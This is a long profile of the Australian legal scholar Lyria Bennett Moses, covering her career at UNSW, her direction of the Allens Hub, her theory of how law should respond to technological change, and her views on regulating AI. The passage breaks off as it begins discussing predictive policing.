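# Lyria Bennett Moses: career, main works and public roles

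## Who is Lyria Bennett Moses, and what posts has she held?

Lyria Bennett Moses is an Australian legal scholar who studies how law responds to technological change. She is a professor at UNSW Sydney (the University of New South Wales), where she also earned her first degrees. Since 2003 she has written about in vitro fertilisation, railways, nanotechnology, police data and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. She is now Academic Director, Research, in UNSW's Division of Research and Enterprise. Before that she was Head of the School of Law, Society and Criminology, and from 2017 to 2024 she directed the UNSW Allens Hub for Technology, Law and Innovation, a research partnership between the law faculty and the law firm Allens.

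In a *Featured Fellow* interview with the Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia, Bennett Moses said she likes to think about how law should respond to technological change. As an example, she asked whether Australia should pass an AI Act, as the European Union has, or reform the general law, say by fixing discrimination law so that it covers human, machine and hybrid decisions alike. The first option regulates AI as such, while the second addresses discrimination however it arises. UNSW also lists the problems with treating technology as an object of regulation among her main subjects.

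### Mathematics, law and a judge's chambers

Lyria Bennett Moses left Ascham, a Sydney school, in 1993 as equal dux (joint top of her year). The school's November 2024 profile, *Professor Lyria Bennett Moses*, credits a teacher there with her interest in mathematics. She enrolled in both science and law at UNSW. Her first-class honours were in science, and she won the University Medal in pure mathematics in 1999. Her UNSW staff page, also titled *Professor Lyria Bennett Moses*, lists both degrees and a Graduate Diploma in Legal Practice from the College of Law, the kind of practical training law graduates take before admission as lawyers.

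Mathematics did not become her profession, but some of the research she supervises is quantitative. Her staff page lists four student research projects under her supervision, including one to find a quantitative method of interpreting statutes and another that applies quantitative approaches to migration and refugee law.

Her time in legal practice seems to have been short. She worked in Sydney at Freehills, a commercial firm now part of Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, and then as associate to Justice Margaret Stone of the Federal Court of Australia. A judge's associate, called a law clerk in the United States, is a lawyer, usually a young one, who helps one judge with legal research and the running of cases. Ascham lists the two jobs in that order without dates, but they appear to fall between the 1999 medal and 2002, when she had a post at Columbia Law School in New York.

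### Columbia and the doctorate

The Columbia years are easier to date, because law journals print a note about the author on an article's first page. In *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* (2003), Bennett Moses described herself as "Associate in Law and JSD Candidate". In *Understanding Legal Responses to Technological Change of In Vitro Fertilization* (2005), she gave the dates of the associateship as 2002 to 2004. An Associate in Law at Columbia holds a junior academic position in the law school, not a job with a judge. By 2005 she also had Columbia's LLM, a master's degree in law.

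The JSD is an American research doctorate in law, roughly equivalent to a PhD, and mostly attracts people who intend to become academics. It is different from the JD, the ordinary American law degree. Her topic, according to Ascham, was "The Impact of Technological Change on Law". She published at least three articles on it while she was a candidate. The first compares courts and parliaments as places for adapting law to new technology. The second grew out of the first and applies the comparison to IVF in three countries. The third defends the idea of a general theory of the subject. She thanked the Columbia professor Harold Edgar in all three.

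In the third article, *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?*, Bennett Moses (2007) also explained how she came to the topic. As a law student, she had often found that the most interesting hypotheticals and research topics were built on some new, or once new, technology. She counted more than forty law journals that claimed to deal with law and technology, but wrote that most lawyers in the area specialised by technology or by branch of law, and that interest in a general theory was fairly recent. Two of the people she thanked, Gaia Bernstein and Arthur Cockfield, were among the few then working towards one. She also chose to work on general theory for her doctorate.

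She completed her JSD while holding a teaching job in Sydney, not in New York. The 2007 author note lists her as a lecturer at UNSW and still a JSD candidate. She had the degree by June 2014, when a law faculty blog at the University of Oxford (2014) listed "Dr Lyria Bennett Moses" among the speakers for a programme of talks largely about Big Data. No public source gives a more precise date.

### Lecturer to professor

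Bennett Moses's earliest known rank at UNSW is lecturer, which she held in 2007. The university does not appear to have published the year it first appointed her or the dates of her promotions. Australian academics normally rise from lecturer to senior lecturer, associate professor and then professor, and the evidence for most of her rise is how other people introduced her.

Her early research at UNSW was broader than the later profiles suggest. UNSW's *Select Publications* lists articles on land law as well as technology. In a 2008 *Sydney Law Review* article, she combined the two interests by considering how property law applies in new contexts, "from cells to cyberspace". The title of a 2010 conference paper includes the question of whether nano-specific problems require nano-specific solutions. She raised nearly the same question about AI with the Academy of the Social Sciences.

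UNSW also funded several of her small projects through its own schemes, including work on virtual worlds, the regulation of internet content and adapting law to new technology. One was a teaching project that tested having students sit their examinations on computers.

By the mid-2010s, she was doing much of her research in larger teams. At the 2014 talks, she and two UNSW Law colleagues, Janet Chan and Fleur Johns, discussed how Big Data was influencing judges and police. She then became a key researcher and project leader in the Data to Decisions Cooperative Research Centre, a partnership between Australian universities, government and industry, where she worked on the use of data by police and national security agencies. Her staff page lists five projects from that centre, all complete. She later co-led the law and policy theme at a second Cooperative Research Centre, for cyber security,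 and that work is also complete.

Bennett Moses seems to have become a full professor around the time the Allens Hub opened in November 2017. She was an associate professor when the Hub was new. *Moses steps up at UNSW*, an undated notice in the higher-education newsletter Campus Morning Mail, gives her the same rank. It reports her appointment to lead a UNSW "Grand Challenge", a programme of public discussion and research on living with twenty-first-century technology. She was a professor and the Hub's director by May 2019, according to *About our Presenter*, a Law Society of NSW speaker biography.

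She held several smaller positions in the same period. An early profile, the UNSW Allens Hub's *Lyria Bennett Moses*, lists her as academic co-director of the Cyberspace Law and Policy Community and as the teacher of a course in which students designed technology to improve access to justice. More recently, she has taught courses on cyber security regulation and on law and technology in comparative perspective, as well as an online course on "cyber and the law".

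In 2020 she held a visiting chair at Singapore Management University as Jones Day Professor in Commercial Law, according to UNSW's list of her awards. Singapore Management University's *Lyria Bennett Moses*, a profile written some years later, doesn't mention the chair, but it is short and about her UNSW posts, so the omission probably means little.

### Associate dean, head of school, academic director

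Bennett Moses then held three management posts. The first was Associate Dean (Research), in charge of the faculty's research. Standards Australia's *Lyria Bennett Moses* gives her both this title and that of director of the Hub, so she held the two posts together for a time. She also co-chaired a national network of law associate deans for research, and in that role helped lead work on a framework for measuring the quality of legal research.

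Bennett Moses had just finished a term as associate dean when UNSW announced her appointment as Head of the School of Law, Society and Criminology in August 2024. UNSW did not say when that term began. The school is the largest in the Faculty of Law and Justice, and it alone runs the university's criminology degree and practical legal training. The head's job is to manage staff and teaching, and it clearly cut into her research time. She told the Academy of the Social Sciences that she thinks about law and technology "when not teaching or managing", and that she does not get the university holidays off.

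Her staff page listed her as Head of School in December 2025 and as Academic Director, Research, in the Division of Research and Enterprise by August 2026. UNSW seems to have published no date for this latest move, and staff pages can lag behind events, so these months only roughly indicate when it happened.

UNSW's *University Research Committee (URC) Membership* (2026), dated 29 October 2026, confirms this post but gives the title slightly differently, as Academic Director, Office of the Pro-Vice-Chancellor, Research and Enterprise. She is listed as an invited attendee, not a member. The law faculty has two nominated members, so she does not attend on its behalf. Most of the other invited attendees run university-wide services such as research strategy, grants and contracts, and commercialisation, which suggests that her job now concerns UNSW's research as a whole.

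### Profiles that are out of date

An online search for her will probably turn up an older title first. Many profiles still list her as director of the Allens Hub, which closed on 1 June 2024. They include those from the Australian Academy of Law and Standards Australia, and at least two from UNSW, both titled *Lyria Bennett Moses*, one on the Grand Challenges site and the other on the site of a UNSW research institute. Singapore Management University's profile is newer but lists her previous post, head of the school.

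The old profiles are still useful for what she was doing at the time. The Grand Challenges page, for instance, lists her as a current project leader at the Data to Decisions centre, so it must date from before that work ended. For her current position, the staff page and the committee list of October 2026 are better sources.

### Fellowships, a prize and editorial boards

The Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia elected her a fellow in 2024. She is also a fellow of the Australian Academy of Law and of the Royal Society of New South Wales. All three fellowships are honours from learned societies, not jobs.

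In 2016, Bennett Moses shared the Australian Academy of Law's essay prize. The subject was artificial intelligence in legal practice, courts and legal education, so she was writing about AI and the courts well before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made it an everyday topic for lawyers.

Bennett Moses is on the editorial boards of four journals: *Technology and Regulation*; *Law, Technology and Humans*; the *Journal of Cross-Disciplinary Research in Computational Law*; and *Law in Context*. The third best fits her mixed training, since it publishes work that both lawyers and computer scientists can read.

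Bennett Moses is a past chair of the Australian chapter of the Society on Social Implications of Technology, and she stayed on the chapter's executive committee after her term. The society is part of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a worldwide professional body that also writes technical standards. She has worked on AI standards through the IEEE and Standards Australia. She has also served on the New South Wales Information and Privacy Advisory Committee, according to a later UNSW Allens Hub profile, *Professor Lyria Bennett Moses*.

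## How does she think law should respond to new technology?

Bennett Moses thinks most new technology needs no special response from the law, because existing law already covers most of what people do with it. In a 2003 article, she gave the example of murder, which is the same crime whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly invented device. She also complained there that people who say the law can't "keep up" rarely explain what keeping up would involve. Much of her later work is about when new technology does cause legal problems, and who should deal with them.

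### Courts first, then Parliament

Early on, in 2003, Bennett Moses argued that courts should often respond to new technology before Parliament does, although people who want the law changed usually ask for a statute. Australian judges develop the common law by deciding cases. She argued that the common law often copes better with technology that is still changing, because a statute ties judges to its words.

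She imagined a rule that anyone driving a horse-drawn carriage must compensate any pedestrian they injure, however carefully they drove. If the rule is in a statute, it probably won't cover cars when they are invented, since a court can't easily call a car a horse-drawn carriage. If judges made the rule, a later judge can ask what it was for and extend it to cars. She therefore advised Parliament to "wait and see" before amending existing law, and to step in if the courts reached bad results.

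Another reason she preferred courts was that lobbying can be one-sided. Few people expect to be defamed online, for example, so hardly anyone lobbies on behalf of future victims, while internet providers are organised and know they will sooner or later host something defamatory. Once there is a lawsuit, both the victim and the provider have a lot at stake and hire lawyers.

She also wrote that courts can't ban technologies or create licensing schemes, and that they hear one dispute at a time. If the faulty rule is in a statute, usually only Parliament can fix it. Her advice depends on judges being willing to adapt their own rules. If they treat the wording of old judgments as fixed, the common law loses its advantage.

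For technology that is risky but not bad enough to ban, she looked first to tort law, under which people can sue for injuries and other losses. Tort law applies from the day an invention appears, so designers have a reason to think about safety before any regulator exists. But she listed six circumstances in which it may be too weak, so that government has to set standards or require licences or approvals:

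- The harm is spread over many people, so few of them will sue.
- Victims would struggle to prove their case, for example to show what caused the harm.
- The general standards of tort law are too vague to guide anyone.
- The damage to health appears only after a long time.
- The costs and benefits are too tangled for a single judge to weigh.
- The businesses responsible are powerful enough to escape liability through unfair contracts.

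Bennett Moses wrote this list long before anyone proposed an AI Act, but it is a good test of her views on AI.

### Four kinds of legal problem

In her 2005 study of in vitro fertilisation (IVF), Bennett Moses introduced a four-part classification of the legal problems that follow technological change. *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) gives the fullest account of it and also applies it to railways, computers and genetic testing. She was interested in technology that lets people do things, make things or form relationships that were not practically possible before. An electric can opener saves time but raises no legal question, whereas IVF raised many and provides examples of all four types of problem.

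The first type is a call for new rules. IVF raised health, safety and social concerns, and some people wanted to restrict or prohibit it. In 1995, the Australian state of Victoria passed an Infertility Treatment Act that specified who could carry out the procedures and required counselling and record-keeping. New rules can also encourage a technology, as when some governments required health insurers to cover IVF.

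Another type is uncertainty about how old rules apply. In *Davis v. Davis*, a divorced couple in Tennessee fought over their frozen embryos. The trial judge treated the embryos as children and gave custody to the wife. An appeal court gave the couple joint control. The state's Supreme Court then held that embryos were neither persons nor property, and decided the case by balancing the couple's interests. IVF also made the word "mother" ambiguous, since one woman could provide the egg and another give birth.

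Old rules may also cover too much or too little. In her other 2007 article, Bennett Moses noted that in most places "stealing" an embryo was not a crime. This became a problem in California in the 1990s, when three fertility doctors connected with the University of California at Irvine were accused of using embryos without consent. Prosecutors believed they could not charge the doctors with theft because embryos were not property. The only doctor still in the United States was eventually convicted of mail fraud over insurance bills. As an example of a rule that covered too much, she cited a case in which a court held that a woman who used donor sperm had committed adultery.

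The last type is obsolescence, where a rule has lost its purpose or usefulness. Victoria's 1995 Act defined the procedures it covered by the transfer of eggs, sperm or embryos to "the body of a woman". Bennett Moses pointed out that if doctors could grow an embryo in an artificial womb, the Act would not apply until Parliament amended it. She also gave a real example, an 1872 California law that presumed a husband was the father of his wife's child if the couple lived together and he was not impotent. The rule was sensible when nobody could test paternity. California changed it in 1980 to let blood tests prove otherwise.

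The types overlap. The artificial womb would make the Victorian Act obsolete, but one could equally say that the Act covers too little, and Bennett Moses accepted that the two problems can amount to the same thing. The classification is probably most useful as a checklist, and she offered one. The first step is to list the new things, activities and relationships and consider whether any should be banned or restricted. The second is to go through the existing rules and consider whether each one applies and whether its purpose suggests that it should. She admitted that doing this rigorously might take a whole career.

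Bennett Moses thinks new technology poses a distinct problem for law because lawmakers can't always plan for it. Plenty of laws are vague or badly aimed for other reasons, but she argues that lawmakers can usually prevent those faults. Someone drafting a ban on vehicles in a park can decide whether it covers bicycles, but nobody drafting a law about mothers in 1800 could have planned for egg donation.

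She also distinguishes technological change from social change. Bennett Moses observed that people who repeal a racist law usually say it was always wrong, whereas nobody thinks railway law was needed before there were railways. This distinction seems right in the clearest cases, but attitudes and technology often change together, as they did with IVF, and then it is harder to say which change made the old rule bad.

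### Why neutral wording is not enough

A common remedy is the technology-neutral rule, which is worded to apply whatever technology people use. Bennett Moses favours careful general wording, but in *Recurring Dilemmas* she used the example of car brakes to show how little it can guarantee.

Suppose a law requires every car to have anti-lock brakes. That is unfair to any other system that works equally well, so Parliament rewrites the law to require every car to stop within a certain distance, from a certain speed, on a wet road. Now all existing brakes compete on equal terms. But if someone then invents a car that stops slowly and bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits, it will be illegal even though it is just as safe. Parliament could keep making the rule more general until it said only that everyone must act so as to preserve human life, but no engineer could design a car from that rule.

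She concluded that lawmakers should aim for the most general rule that still works in practice and leave the rest to other institutions. Expert agencies can fill in the details and change them faster than a parliament can. Judges can interpret rules by their purpose, and law reform bodies can look for rules that no longer fit. The American scholar Guido Calabresi wanted to let judges in effect repeal outdated statutes, but she thought truly obsolete statutes with a clear purpose were too rare to justify giving judges so much power.

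One part of this plan relied on the *Chevron* doctrine to settle uncertainties quickly. Under that doctrine, American courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but the US Supreme Court overruled it in 2024. Agencies can still make detailed rules where Congress has given them the power, but they can no longer expect courts to defer to them on what a statute means.

### When she accepts a technology-specific rule

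Bennett Moses does accept some technology-specific rules, which apply only where people use a defined technology. In 2011 she gave the example of a New South Wales law that required beekeepers to use frame hives. If Parliament wants to require frame hives, it cannot say so in broader terms. Road rules that distinguish bicycles from cars are also easier to follow than rules based on a vehicle's width and speed.

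Her usual example of how a narrow law can go wrong is the US Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984, which protected the layout of computer chips from copying. Ways of designing and making chips changed, and hardly anyone has sued under the Act. She also worried that narrow laws can leave gaps, that they are expensive to run side by side, and that an industry that knows more than its regulators can shape them to suit itself.

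She often prefers a compromise in which a general law applies and a few special rules deal with whatever is unusual. For embryos, this would mean treating them as property in cases of theft or damage but banning their sale. After the Irvine scandal, California made it a crime to take embryos without consent, but the new offence did not cover destroying them without permission or handling them carelessly. Under her approach, ordinary property law would have covered both.

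### From technology to sociotechnical change

She objects to making technology a law's "regulatory target", meaning the thing the law is about. She published an article on this in 2013, subtitled *Problems with "Technology" as a Regulatory Target*, and explained her objection on the podcast Technology & Security in 2025. All law already regulates technology, she said. Anyone who sells a new gadget makes a contract and may have to comply with the Sale of Goods Act. Nearly everything that road rules govern, apart from pedestrians, is technology, but nobody calls them technology regulation because people have stopped noticing that cars are technology.

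Her 2017 chapter in an Oxford handbook is titled *Regulating in the Face of Socio-Technical Change*. Sociotechnical change is change in what people can make, do or relate to through technology, considered together with the social practices around it. This wording shifts the focus from the technology to what has changed. Lawmakers who set out to regulate drones must first define a drone. If they instead ask what drones have changed, they might start with privacy, or with who may fly over a garden, and find that the existing law needs only a small repair.

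*Technology and the Trajectory of Myth*, her book with David Grant, also came out in 2017. It is about the myths through which people understand technology, and has less to do with law reform than the articles do.

### What this means for AI

Bennett Moses's main example for AI is discrimination. In her Academy interview she raised reforming discrimination law as an alternative to an AI Act, and on Technology & Security she explained how that reform would work.

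Machine-learning systems find patterns in data about the past, and if people were treated unfairly then, the patterns will include that unfairness. Australian discrimination laws often ask whether someone made a decision "by reason of" sex, race or another protected characteristic. Their drafters had a prejudiced boss in mind. Suppose an employer uses software to choose whom to interview. The developer has removed sex from the data, but the software still rejects more women because other details in the applications correlate with sex. Nobody intended this, and it is unclear whether the software has rejected anyone "by reason of" sex.

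Bennett Moses would address discrimination involving AI by asking what discrimination law is meant to achieve and rewriting the parts that fail, rather than by passing a law about AI. She described the EU's AI Act as a law about AI, and noted that it repeatedly gives discrimination as a reason for its rules. An applicant who unfairly loses a job has the same complaint whether a person or software made the decision. People and software also increasingly make decisions together, so she doesn't want separate rules for human and automated decisions.

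The podcast's host, Miah Hammond-Errey, recalled that in a 2022 TEDx talk Bennett Moses had urged governments to put human needs and human rights at the centre of the systems they build. Asked how governments were doing three years later, Bennett Moses replied "Not terribly well". She said they were still defining a technology first and then working out what law it needed, and she extended that criticism to the Australian discussion of special controls for "high risk" AI.

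Her argument is persuasive for discrimination, which is much older than AI and already has its own statutes. It also fits what she wrote in 2003. The faulty words are in statutes, so waiting for the courts would probably not be enough, and Parliament would have to act.

### The case for AI-specific law

Supporters of AI-specific law can reply that some of the difficulties come from the technology itself. People affected by an AI system often can't see how it reached its result, or even that someone used it. One faulty model can affect thousands of people at many companies. The developer is often best placed to find the fault, but general law may apply only to the employer or government department that used the system.

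*Beyond the Iudex Threshold* (2024) argues that intent and causation, on which much law depends, do not work for regulating machine judgments. It proposes prohibiting some uses, regulating others according to risk, and requiring human oversight. Bennett Moses has a good answer on intent, which is to rewrite discrimination law so that it no longer depends on a human decision-maker's reasons. She has less of an answer on causation, because a better legal test is not much use to a rejected applicant who has no access to the software and can't show what it did.

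Her 2003 list of six circumstances can be applied to AI, although she has not done so on the podcast or in the Academy interview. At least four of them seem to be common with AI. A biased model can do a little harm to a great many people, few of whom will sue. Proof is difficult when the system is opaque. A duty to "take reasonable care" gives a developer little guidance on how much testing to do, and a judge hearing one claim is badly placed to weigh accuracy against privacy and fairness for everyone else. So there is a strong case for legislation by her own standards. Parliament could legislate without passing an AI Act, by requiring the makers of decision-making software to test it and keep records, whether or not it counts as AI. But that would still impose new duties on developers, which goes further than repairing discrimination law.

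In *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption*, Liu, Maas and colleagues argue more broadly that AI disrupts the legal system as a whole and that lawyers need a new model to analyse it. Bennett Moses is generally suspicious of such claims. She said on the podcast that she had lived through similar excitement about medical technology, nanotechnology and big data, and that each time people forgot what they had learned from the one before. Past exaggeration is a reason to be careful, but AI could still be different.

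She described one AI problem that her method does little to solve. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn associations between words from huge amounts of text, and those associations influence how the models write about men and women or about historical events. Someone has to decide whether to adjust them, and at present big technology companies do. She called this the technology issue that keeps her awake at night, but she did not necessarily want governments to decide either. She could not point to a statute and say which words to change, as she could with discrimination, and she said the answers were hard.

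Recent experience supports her warning that technology-specific rules go out of date. According to *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025), policymakers spent about a decade designing their tools around predictive AI, the kind that scores or classifies people. Many of the features they relied on matter less for generative AI, which produces text and images and has a different training process and supply chain. But the paper also counts against her view in one respect, because it says that enforcing even existing laws against generative AI will take new tools. A general rule against discrimination may therefore still need technology-specific methods of inspection.

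### How other scholars have used and differed from her theory

Some later writers cite Bennett Moses's 2007 work for the idea that technology is pulling further ahead of the law, but this is only part of her view. The subtitle of *Recurring Dilemmas* does refer to the law's race to keep up, and she ends the article by calling for a more methodical approach as change speeds up. But in her other article of that year, she wrote that legal problems caused by new technology are relatively rare and quite specific, and that talk of a race overstates them.

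Scholars looking for a general approach have found her definition of technology useful. In *Structuring Techlaw*, Crootof and Ard cite her on the range of possible definitions and define technology as tools and techniques that extend human capability, excluding law and other regulatory systems. Like her, they object to treating every new technology as an exception. Kaminski's *Technological "Disruption" of the Law's Imagined Scene* (2023) comes close to her account of rules that no longer fit. Policymakers have a setting in mind when they make a rule, and if sociotechnical change alters that setting, the rule can stop serving its goals even though its wording is the same. This resembles the California paternity rule, but Kaminski pays more attention to the policy bargain behind a rule. Lawmakers may need to reopen that bargain as well as revise the wording.

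*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) is much more sceptical of legislation. It describes a recurring pattern, from the printing press to ChatGPT, in which new technology leads to fear and then to statutes that protect established companies and discourage experiment. It favours the general tools of the common law as the most powerful means of governing technological change. Much of this resembles a bolder version of Bennett Moses's 2003 article, in which she advised "wait and see" and worried about lobbying. Her views on what Parliament should do are less similar. She described when the common law falls short and what governments could do about it, and her main proposal for AI is to amend a set of statutes.

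## What was the Allens Hub, and what did she do as its director?

The Allens Hub was a group of UNSW academics and research students who worked on law and technology with money from the law firm Allens. Bennett Moses directed it from November 2017 until it closed on 1 June 2024.

### Why she set it up

Around the end of 2021, Bennett Moses explained the idea behind the Hub in Allens' *Lyria Bennett Moses and Jacqui Downes*, a joint interview with a partner at the firm. She had noticed that academics who studied the legal problems of different technologies were "working in silos", and she wondered whether people working on AI could learn from the legal problems that computers, genetic testing and railways had caused. She had used the same three examples in *Recurring Dilemmas* in 2007, so the Hub was partly an attempt to get others to work the way she already did.

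She also said that no Australian research centre was then looking at the intersection of law and technology. In the UNSW Allens Hub's final *Annual Report* (2024), she and her deputy, Katharine Kemp, made the narrower claim that nothing else in Australia had such a broad focus on how legal institutions and lawyers might manage disruptive technology. The later claim fits her complaint better, because the specialists already existed but worked separately.

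Allens wanted the Hub because its clients were asking about new technology and the firm wanted to know how technology would affect its own business. When Allens announced the Hub, its managing partner, Richard Spurio, said the firm would be able to "fast track academic research into real-world advice" for clients. Anna Collyer, the partner in charge of innovation, said the law was in many cases "unable to keep up with the pace of change". Bennett Moses had objected to this kind of language in 2003, but she used similar language herself in the announcement, saying that legal systems were "working hard to keep pace".

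### How it worked

The Hub divided its research into streams, each led by an academic. It had ten when Allens and UNSW formally launched it in March 2018. One was about financial technology and another about digital tools to protect migrant workers from exploitation. Others dealt with whether control of data gives a company market power, and whether the law should recognise robots or synthetic life forms as "persons".

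Most streams ran on small sums. In 2021 the Hub approved a total of $62,961 in seed funding for them, which was meant to help stream leaders win larger grants elsewhere. By the end, the stream on the right to repair had a related Australian Research Council grant of $341,374, and the one on access to justice had $250,000 from a New South Wales fund. It is hard to tell whether the seed money led to these grants, since established researchers apply for grants anyway.

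The Law Society of NSW, the professional body for the state's solicitors, paid separately for the stream on the future of the legal profession, known as FLIP. Law Society of NSW's *New innovation and technology hub* (2017) gives the amount as $250,000 a year for five years. Michael Legg, another UNSW law professor, led the stream and reported on it directly to the Law Society. The Hub's annual reports include FLIP's work, such as a book on AI and the legal profession by Legg and Felicity Bell, although Bennett Moses did not lead the stream and Allens did not fund it.

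Two committees oversaw the Hub. The advisory board, which had up to 17 members, met two or three times a year to discuss strategy. Its members over the years included Federal Court judges, people from the corporate regulator and the bank Westpac, and partners from Allens and its international ally Linklaters. The smaller steering committee had more power and oversaw the annual plan, major activities and the budget, including how much each stream received.

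Collyer represented Allens on the steering committee until the end of 2020. Gavin Smith, who headed the firm's technology practice, then took over. Ian McGill was the first Allens partner on the advisory board, and Jacqui Downes, the partner in the joint interview, joined it in 2021.

Monika Zalnieriute was the Hub's research fellow until August 2020 and later ran its AI stream. Kayleen Manwaring led work on connected devices and became the Hub's senior fellow. Kemp, who works on privacy, competition and consumer law, was a member for years and became deputy director in July 2023, eleven months before the Hub closed.

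### The director's job

At first Bennett Moses ran many face-to-face events and workshops. The pandemic stopped most of them, which she said gave the Hub time for much more policy work with government. In 2021 the Hub held roundtables with officials on digital identity, data sharing and cyber security, and 97 people registered for one on digital identity. In the Allens Hub's *Annual Report* (2022), which covers 2021, she wrote that such meetings let researchers discuss ideas rather than simply put forward a position.

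She also supervised student interns, helped develop international AI standards and gave many talks. In the Hub's last 17 months, she spoke to company lawyers, barristers, computer scientists and parliamentary researchers, among others, and gave evidence to parliamentary committees. In August 2023 she addressed a conference of legislative drafters, the people who write statutes, on the problems with technology-specific regulation.

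### What the Hub's numbers count

Allens counted 22 academics at the Hub's launch. The Hub's *Annual Report* for 2020 lists 46 researchers and research students, and there were 49 a year later. When the Hub announced that it would close, it claimed a community of 50 researchers, more than 350 publications and 86 policy submissions. The final annual report lists 63 members, more than 400 publications and 93 submissions. Most of the difference is probably due to the Hub's work in the months after the announcement.

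These are the Hub's own figures, and they measure its output rather than its effect. The Hub also counted work broadly. Its final list of publications includes an article on contract penalties in Malaysia, which the author would presumably have written anyway. Of the 19 submissions listed for 2021, Bennett Moses wrote or co-wrote ten, and most of the others are by Zalnieriute or Kemp alone. Members wrote all this work, but we can't tell from the lists how much of it they would have written without the Hub.

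The Hub tried to track what happened to its submissions. It reported that the Australian Human Rights Commission's 2021 report on technology cited it 35 times, and a Victorian parliamentary inquiry into anti-vilification laws 13 times. So officials had read the submissions, though they may have cited some only to disagree. In the final report, Bennett Moses and Kemp acknowledged that actual change, such as better laws, is often hard to measure.

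### A conference on banks, governments and AI

She named the *Money, Power and AI* conference, which the Hub's AI stream held on 29 and 30 November, as a highlight of 2021. Its theme was that governments are adopting automated methods much like those of banks. Public agencies increasingly collect data on people to predict what they will do, as banks have long done, which makes it harder to distinguish private power from public power.

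The first day was held in UNSW's law building and streamed live, and online sessions ran in English and Spanish over both days. Entry was free, according to the event page, UNSW Sydney's *Money, Power and AI*. It was the only event the Hub managed to hold even partly in person that year. The organisers planned from the start to turn selected papers into a book, which Cambridge University Press published free online as *Money, Power, and AI* (Bednarz and Zalnieriute, 2023). Both editors had been Hub members. Bennett Moses supported the project as director, but the research stream organised it.

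### Cyber security and the Consumer Data Right

Her own work at the Hub was more often about cyber security. Much of the money for this came from the Cyber Security Cooperative Research Centre, whose law and policy theme she co-led. In 2021 the centre provided more than $500,000 in new funding, nearly twice what Allens paid the Hub that year, though some of it may have been for later years. It paid for a research fellow, Susanne Lloyd-Jones, to study how law and policy can adapt to new cyber threats. In March 2024 the Hub held a workshop through the centre on "quantum resilience", which means preparing for quantum computers that can break today's encryption.

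A separate contract with the federal Treasury led to two reports on the Consumer Data Right. This scheme lets bank and energy customers have their data sent to another approved business, for instance to find a better deal. Every company has to send data in a format the others can read and check who is asking for it, and an official called the Data Standards Chair sets the standards for this. Treasury wanted advice on how the Chair should deal with security risks, and the UNSW teams did most of the work in about five weeks in mid-2022.

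In *Considerations for Managing Cyber Threats to the Consumer Data Standards* (2022), Bennett Moses, Buckland and colleagues recommended threat modelling, which means working out in advance who might attack a system and how. They wanted an independent team to do this as soon as practicable and then at least every two years, and to publish the results once there had been time to fix any serious weaknesses. They argued that the Chair should consider customers who misunderstand the system and key staff who leave, as well as hackers. They also recommended a panel of security experts and regular emergency drills. The insurance broker Willis Towers Watson contributed the section on likely attackers, from foreign governments to careless employees.

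In the other report, *Risk Management for the Consumer Data Standards*, Bennett Moses, Kemp and colleagues (2022) found a more basic legal problem. The law required the Chair to make binding standards on eight subjects, but none of the standards issued so far stated that it was binding, so under the scheme's own rules none of them was. Customers might well have assumed that businesses had to follow the security standards, but the government's power to enforce them was weaker than it looked. Bennett Moses and her colleagues recommended issuing binding standards.

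The risk report also objected to treating the standards as mere technical specifications. The standards affect privacy because they influence what customers learn before consenting and whether customers can limit the amount of data they share. Yet Parliament does not scrutinise the standards, because they don't count as legislation. A purely technical review could easily have missed both points, so this is a good example of what lawyers can add to a cyber security project.

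The reports did not come out until early 2024. According to UNSW Allens Hub's *UNSW Consumer Data Right reports released to public* (2024), the findings stayed confidential while officials put the critical recommendations into effect. If so, this is better evidence of influence than citations. But the claim comes from UNSW itself, which did not specify which recommendations it meant.

### Taking money from a law firm

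Allens is a law firm whose clients have a stake in what the law says, so it is reasonable to ask what it got for funding the Hub. The Hub always described itself as an "independent community of scholars". It was also open about Allens's role, and described the steering committee as the firm's main way to offer "advice, direction and feedback".

In 2021 Allens held one of the committee's six seats, the Law Society held another, and UNSW academics held the other four. The committee oversaw plans and budgets, so Allens had some say in which subjects received money. Its listed duties did not include approving publications or submissions.

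Some of the Hub's accounts are public too. Allens first agreed to fund the Hub for three years, and the pandemic delayed the renewal. Allens paid nothing in 2020, and the Hub spent about $217,000 of its savings. In June 2021 Allens paid $276,788 for the following year, at the start of a second three-year term. If the other two payments were similar, the firm paid about $830,000 over the second term. The Hub does not seem to have published the sponsorship agreement, which would be the best place to look for any conditions.

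None of this is evidence that Allens influenced a finding. Hub members felt free to criticise business. In 2023, for example, Kemp published a report whose title describes the privacy practices of popular fertility apps as "unfair and unsafe". The challenges listed in the annual report for 2021 include cancelled events, stretched support staff and the wait for Allens to renew, but no complaints about law-firm money. An annual report is an unlikely place for such complaints, though, so their absence is weak evidence that there were none.

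### The closure

The Hub told its newsletter readers about the closure in November 2023. Bennett Moses said the Hub had "changed both minds and policies". Spurio said Allens was proud of its association with the Hub and had enjoyed connecting its research with the corporate world. Smith praised the Hub's contribution to policy debate and thanked Bennett Moses for her "incredible energy". Andrew Lynch, the dean of law, thanked the firm for its money and its insights from practice.

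Neither partner gave a reason for closing the Hub. The simplest explanation is that its funding ended, since Allens's second term of sponsorship finished the day the Hub closed. Nobody has explained publicly why there wasn't a third term, or whether Allens or UNSW decided against one.

When the Hub released its final report in October 2024, it said that its work on the issues would "of course, continue" (UNSW Allens Hub, 2024). The UNSW Public Interest Law & Tech Initiative, which Kemp leads, is an obvious successor for some of that work and received the Hub's remaining funds. Like the Hub, the initiative calls itself an independent community of scholars, but it focuses on using law and technology in the public interest and puts more emphasis on students and early-career researchers.

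UNSW's Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession also covers FLIP's subject. Bell, a former research fellow in the stream, is now the centre's deputy director, according to the archived website of the UNSW Allens Hub.

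## What has she found and advised on AI in policing, government and courts?

Bennett Moses has done most of her applied research on AI in three settings: policing, government decisions about individuals, and the courts. She rarely recommends a ban. She usually advises working out what problem a tool is meant to solve, testing whether it solves it, and making sure that somebody can be held accountable for the result. But she thinks AI should not replace judges, even if it learns to write judgments as well as they do.

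### Predictive policing

In the 2010s, police forces in several countries bought software to forecast crime. A typical program used records of past burglaries or car thefts to identify the small areas most at risk that day, and marked them on a map for patrols. Bennett Moses studied these tools with the criminologist Janet Chan, partly through the Data to Decisions centre. Their main article on the subject appeared online in 2016 and in print in 2018.

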